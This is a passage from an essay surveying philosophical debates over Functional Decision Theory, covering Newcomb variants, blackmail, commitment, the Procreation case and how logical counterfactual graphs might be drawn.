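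Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on results, pointing out that FDT agents lose less on average because blackmailers mostly leave them alone. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population, but he would compare agents who face the same problem, however they came to face it. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Choosing between these two measures is much the same as choosing whether to condition on the letter, so neither measure can settle the argument. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

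### Four versions of "do"

In *Operationalizing FDT*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, Vivek Hebbar traces the difference to an ambiguity in the definition of the "do" intervention. Under one definition, the agent cuts the arrows into the node and conditions on its new value. Under the other, she also forgets whatever she has observed downstream of the node. In ordinary CDT the two definitions are equivalent, because anything downstream of her act lies in the future and she can't have observed it yet.

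In a logical graph she can observe what is downstream. The hitchhiker's node is "Does my algorithm pay?", and "I am in town" depends on it through the driver's prediction. By the time she has to decide, she knows that she is in town. She must either keep that knowledge or forget it. Hebbar adds a second choice, whether to cut the incoming arrows at all, which gives four operators. Their results for an agent who has made no prior commitment are:

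| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

The top left cell is the hybrid theory. The two operators that pay give different results in a problem where the agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would do nothing to keep her alive. An agent who leaves the incoming arrows in place burns it, while one who cuts them keeps it. Hebbar is unsure which operator is better, and whether an agent could ever be in that position.

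This ambiguity helps the case that FDT is CDT on logical nodes. A CDT agent never has to choose between the two definitions of "do" in physical cases, so she could adopt the one that includes forgetting without changing any of her ordinary decisions. If she then intervened on a logical node instead of a physical one, she would pay the driver, take one transparent box and refuse the blackmailer.

An agent who forgets only the observations downstream of her choice still wouldn't match the FDT formula everywhere, because the formula leaves out all observations. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only after predicting that she would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Under the FDT formula, paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing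 is worth nothing, so an agent who follows the formula pays. But the coin toss is not downstream of the agent's choice, so an agent who forgets only downstream observations still knows that the coin landed tails, and keeps her $100.

Hebbar's formulation of FDT closes most of this gap by adding a rule never to update on observations. The rule is meant to prevent double counting, not to handle blackmail. Imagine that experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and that she remembers no earlier waking. Under one common rule, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. If she also credits her decision with the winnings from both wakings, she will accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails, which counts the second waking twice. An FDT agent does credit her decision with the results of every copy, so Hebbar has her stop updating. Even then, the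 agent doesn't pay in a version of the mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, unless she has separately committed to ignoring such facts.

### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they would prefer an agent to choose a whole policy, and that they use single actions to keep the exposition simple. An agent who chooses a policy sets F(full) and F(empty) together, so she has no need for q. With transparent boxes she has four policies:

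| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, choosing policies changes FDT's advice only when several agents are involved. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win a prize only if they pick different boxes. An agent who sees 1 and chooses only her response to 1 has to guess what she would do on seeing 2. If she chooses a policy, she can assign a different box to each number.

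Thinking in terms of policies also makes the unperformed acts that Schwarz discusses seem less strange. People judge an insurance policy partly by the years in which they make no claim. But they judge it before they know whether their house will burn down, whereas the agent with the letter already knows she has been unlucky.

### Is it a matter of commitment?

A CDT agent would choose the first row of that table too, if she could commit to a policy before the predictor filled the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had committed to it. Real commitments take foresight and can cost money, and FDT agents don't need them.

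In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts the premise but not the inference. He writes that an agent who could bind herself in advance should do so, but that when the time came she would be carrying out a plan, not deciding anything. He had noticed that few of the one-boxers among his undergraduates were following EDT. They were thinking instead about the advantages of being committed, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes, where an agent following EDT would take both.

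In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes separating the question of which choices are rational, which belongs to decision theory, from the question of how we should bind our future selves to make irrational ones, which belongs to "commitment theory". Everyone could make a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied tests this on a version of William MacAskill's "Bomb" problem. You can see a live bomb in the left box, and taking the right box means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because he expected you to go right. Under FDT, you should take the left box and burn to death, since an agent who goes left almost never finds a bomb. Schmied suggests that taking the left box is easier to accept as loyalty to a past self than as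 the rational choice.

A commitment made today can't influence a prediction made yesterday, so a CDT agent who adopts the great commitment will still differ from an FDT agent if someone has already predicted her. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet modeled them closely enough. Schwarz raises a different worry about blanket commitments with a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, since it punishes an agent for what she does in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference between the two cases, because both demons reward a disposition. A reader of his post replied that people often reward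 trustworthiness and rarely punish it, which is a reasonable answer if the choice to commit depends on which problems one expects to meet.

Schmied doesn't prefer the commitment framing. Wei Dai objected in the comments that one shouldn't concede that the committed act is irrational before ruling out a better account of rationality. In the same discussion, Schmied says that "updateful CDT with logical counterfactuals", another name for the hybrid theory, is enough for cooperating with similar agents but not with one's own past and future selves. Commitment also doesn't replace the logical node, because an agent deciding what to commit to still has to know how the choice of a similar but not identical agent would vary with its own.

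## Two calculators and a father's choice: where the logical graph comes from

Every FDT calculation so far has started from a finished graph. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how an agent could work out such a graph for herself, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

Their example of two calculators leaves out what else would change if a sum had a different answer. Both calculators display 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the correct answer were 3159, the second calculator would presumably show 3159 too, but the effect on everything else is less clear. Anyone who adds the numbers on paper gets the final 6 from 8 + 8 = 16. If the answer ended in 9, then perhaps 8 + 8 would end in 9 as well, which would also change 18 + 8 and many other sums. Or perhaps the usual rules would fail for this one sum and hold for all the others. The example doesn't favor either possibility.

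In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which presents the Bomb problem, William MacAskill traces the consequences of the change further. He argues that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so if one sum came out differently, either mathematics as a whole would be different or every statement would be true. Either way, he ends up imagining a world with no atoms or electrons, which doesn't help him choose between boxes. He regards FDT as a "promissory note" until somebody says which consequences count.

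He also doubts that there is a fact about which machines compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and leaves it out where ours has one. It may be calculating the negative of each sum, or people there may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it calculates just what ours does. The notation alone isn't a problem for an FDT agent, because both displays would change if the sum did, whichever description is right. But physical states can be matched to the steps of a calculation in many ways. On one of them, part of the US economy might count as running the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

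### What an experiment could show

Pearl's methods let a researcher infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Sjölander describes the model behind them, in which an equation computes each variable from its parents in the graph and an error term, which stands for every influence the graph leaves out. People have different error terms, so they differ in whether they smoke and whether they fall ill. A researcher can see whether smoking and illness go together, and whether they still do when she assigns smoking at random.

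6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every trial, so the sum has no error term and no variation to study. A researcher can damage or rewire a calculator, but she can't assign half of her calculators to a world where the sum is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done for other kinds of subjunctive dependence what Pearl did for causation, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate those other kinds.

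An experiment can even seem to refute a logical arrow without testing it. Suppose a robot plays the prisoner's dilemma many times against an exact copy of itself. The copy matches every move, so the robot might conclude that it controls the copy. To check, it chooses its moves by tossing a truly random coin, and the copy does the same with its own coin. Their moves no longer match reliably, and by the usual standards the robot has shown that its moves have no effect on the copy's. That is correct for physical moves, and it is why a CDT agent defects. But the arrow an FDT agent needs starts at the output of the shared program, and the experiment didn't test that arrow because the coins determined the moves instead of the program.

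### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case in which the answer depends on a doubtful arrow. An agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows it would make her life miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, she might well not exist. Schwarz argues that FDT therefore tells her to have one.

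He gives no figures, so let a happy childless life be worth 100, a miserable life 10, and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that the father's choice is tied to hers, and assume that he procreates if it isn't. If she procreates, she exists and is miserable in either case, which is worth 10. If she refuses, then with probability r her father refused too and she never existed, and otherwise she lives happily. Refusing is therefore worth 100(1 − r), and an FDT agent procreates only if r is above 0.9.

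| r | Value of procreating | Value of refusing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5 | Procreate |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Procreate |

A CDT agent refuses whatever the value of r, because she can't affect her father's choice. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that she exists. An FDT agent counts possibilities in which she never existed for the same reason that she counts those in which no blackmail letter arrives.

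The FDT formula does not supply r. It takes a single graph, in which the father's choice either is or isn't tied to the agent's output, and FDT recommends opposite choices on the two graphs. The result also depends on what we assume the father would have done if his choice were not tied to hers. If he would have refused, procreating is worth 10r and refusing is worth 0, so she procreates at any r above zero.

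MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's advice must jump at some point as something like the smoking lesion gradually becomes more like a predictor. The table suggests that this jump is harmless, because the value of refusing changes smoothly with r and only the best choice flips, as can happen in any theory that compares expected utilities. The agent still has to find r, which is the difficult part.

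Readers of Schwarz's post disputed whether the two choices are tied. One argued in 2019 that a perfect tie makes the story contradictory. If each ancestor procreated only because his own existence depended on it, the chain must go back to someone without that reason, and he would have refused and left no descendants. Schwarz replied that he had an imperfect tie in mind. In October 2022 a reader called James objected that the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the way the agent's does, so the two faced different problems and their decisions were not entangled. Schwarz answered that the agent only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and he asked for a proper application of FDT in place of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

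James's objection works if the father was the first in his family to follow FDT. If the grandfather followed it too, the father had the same reason to procreate as his daughter does. But the FDT formula has a separate node for each set of beliefs and observations, and a father and daughter will never share all of theirs, so strictly they are at different nodes. Someone still has to specify whether changing one node changes the other.

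### Which outputs change together?

Schwarz raises the same question in general form. Suppose FDT in fact outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. When an agent supposes that it outputs A in the first, may she assume that it still outputs B′ in the second? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem. The calculation for the transparent boxes implicitly assumed that she may, since it changed the agent's response to a full box but held q, her response to an empty one, fixed.

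Another reader, D, gives an example with more at stake. An aircraft has three identical autopilots that vote on every command, so that a fault in one can't cause a crash. A CDT autopilot expects the other two to agree and outvote it, so it has no reason to choose the right command. An FDT autopilot has a reason, because it supposes that all three issue the same command. But if it also supposes that they issued different commands in the nearly identical situations a moment earlier, the flight it imagines no longer matches its instrument readings. D thinks the plane would crash. Schwarz came to see the worry but wanted a simple worked case to confirm it.

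The autopilot can keep the plane in the air only if it holds fixed its outputs for slightly different readings. Twins in the prisoner's dilemma also have slightly different observations, since one sits in the left room and the other in the right, but they cooperate only if each supposes that both outputs change together. A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to explain why small differences in input matter for the autopilot but not for the twins.

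### Supposing something false

Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, but their method wouldn't work for FDT. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Schwarz notes that they accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one-boxing. By the mathematicians' standard, if it had recommended two-boxing, box B would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. Levinstein and Soares stipulate that copies of a function give identical results even counterfactually. This stipulation identifies one consequence the agent should keep, but doesn't settle which others to discard.

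The problem also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT as well as CDT. The theorem requires the agent's probabilities to stay coherent under a supposition, and Schwarz doubts that they can. While the agent supposes that her function has a different output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. If those axioms entail that the supposition is false, she gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which no classical probability function allows. The theorem also requires an act to be certain on the supposition that the agent chooses it, and this condition fails in the blackmail problem.

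Yudkowsky and Soares could meet the certainty condition by saying that she chooses an output rather than an act, because the output is certain once she supposes it. Her probabilities would still be incoherent. Schwarz considers a representation theorem optional, so FDT could do without one, but it would then lose a formal argument that it is related to CDT.

### Does CDT have the same problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", which was unsettled when they wrote, even though either that claim or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent's task is also narrower, since she only needs to know things like how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. People answer such questions fairly well.

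The comparison suits an agent who is still deliberating and doesn't know her output, just as a mathematician may not know whether a conjecture is true. It is less convincing once she is nearly sure what she will do and must still imagine the alternative, because that is more like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is 3159, which everyone knows is false.

They also reply that CDT agents imagine impossibilities. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature leave an agent only one possible act, yet a CDT agent compares several. So anyone who denies that FDT agents can control their function's output should also deny that deterministic CDT agents can control their acts.

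Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* gives an example in which an impossible supposition leads a CDT agent astray. Someone runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent, and each copy can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press and loses $1 if exactly one does. The copies always act alike, so she can never lose the $1. But if she expects the others not to press, she imagines pressing alone and losing $1, so she doesn't press. Hebbar grants that FDT also relies on impossible suppositions, but finds them more reasonable than this one.

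Schwarz replies that even Pearl's version of CDT plausibly avoids impossible suppositions, and that the versions of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly do. He discusses determinism in another post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. If you had acted differently, it seems either something would have violated a law of nature or the universe would have begun differently. People resist both conclusions, and many philosophers think accepting either causes trouble for CDT. Gallow argues that we can avoid both, but Schwarz isn't convinced.

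So CDT has an open problem too, but a milder one, because the dispute is over which possible universe to consider. A universe that began slightly differently is still possible, and even the lone button press could happen if one of the simulations malfunctioned, but no malfunction could make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159.

Some defenders of FDT have tried to close this gap by arguing that physics is mathematics, so every physical supposition is ultimately a mathematical one. But physical theories usually come with a method for evaluating suppositions, and arithmetic doesn't. Given equations for how a system changes over time, one can suppose the system is in a different state and use the equations to calculate what happens next. This breaks a law at the moment of the change, but the result is well defined. At least one defender has since withdrawn the argument, conceding that it needs more than the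 premise that physics is mathematics.

### Proposals for drawing the graph

The most detailed recent proposal is in *Operationalizing FDT*. Hebbar thinks relations between logical facts can have a direction, much as causal relations do. "My algorithm one-boxes" leads to "the predictor fills the box", and not the other way round. He suggests using conditional independence to find the arrows in the logical graph, as one can with ordinary causes. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once you know a third, learning one gives you no more information about the other.

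In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are independent once you know the output of the agent's function. Two graphs fit this independence equally well, so testing for it can't show which is correct. In the FDT graph, arrows run from the output to both the act and the prediction, so setting the output affects both, and the agent takes one box. In the other graph, an arrow runs from the prediction to the output and another from the output to the act, so setting the output leaves the prediction unchanged, and the agent takes both boxes.

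Hebbar acknowledges that independence alone doesn't determine a graph, but he expects real graphs to be rich enough for some further variable to settle the direction. Here, that variable could be whether the predictor made a mistake. Before the prediction is known, learning whether she made one gives no information about the agent's output. Afterward it does, because a mistaken prediction of one-boxing means that the output was "two boxes". This pattern fits a graph in which the output and the mistake both feed into the prediction, and rules out one where the prediction feeds into the output.

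The test only works while the agent is uncertain, because a fact with probability 1 isn't correlated with anything. So the agent has to forget what it knows, or return to a time before it knew it. This might be possible with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and revises those probabilities step by step as it computes more. An agent could go back to an earlier step and read the correlations there. A logical inductor also helps with Schwarz's worry about coherence, since it need not assign probability 1 to everything that follows from statements it already assigns probability 1. But Joyce's theorem assumes ordinary probabilities, so someone would have to prove a new version. Different steps might also give different correlations, and the agent would then need a reason to pick one.

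Another of Hebbar's proposals avoids the need to forget, because one can compare proofs of facts that one already knows. Two facts count as related if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs combined, which means that the proofs share some steps. Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, he would extend the idea to informal arguments. But a commenter pointed out that this only seems to detect positive relations. Learning that one statement is true can make another less probable, whereas having a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove. An FDT agent needs negative relations too, such as the one between "my function outputs two-boxing" and "box B is full".

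Hebbar's procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it until the independence relations are correct. He says a proper formalization would not need the guess. For now, two people who disagree about the father in Procreation could start from different graphs, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will end with the same one.

### Conditioning on the output

The agent could also do without a graph. In the evidential version of FDT, she conditions on the statement that her function outputs *a*:

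FDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

In Procreation, she would then get r from her own probabilities by asking how likely it is that her father procreated, given that her function outputs "refuse". Nobody would have to decide whether an arrow joins the two choices.

This works only while she gives every output some probability. Once she knows that her function outputs "one box", conditioning on "both boxes" means dividing by zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that no formal definition covers such cases. Logical inductors can keep her uncertain for longer. But conditioning also leads an agent who knows that she picks the best option to overrate the others, a mistake that surgery prevented in TDT.

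Wei Dai prefers the evidential approach. He finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, and knows of no compelling argument for using causal graphs to reason about logical facts. He accepts that the evidential approach has unresolved problems and is glad to see others work on the causal one.
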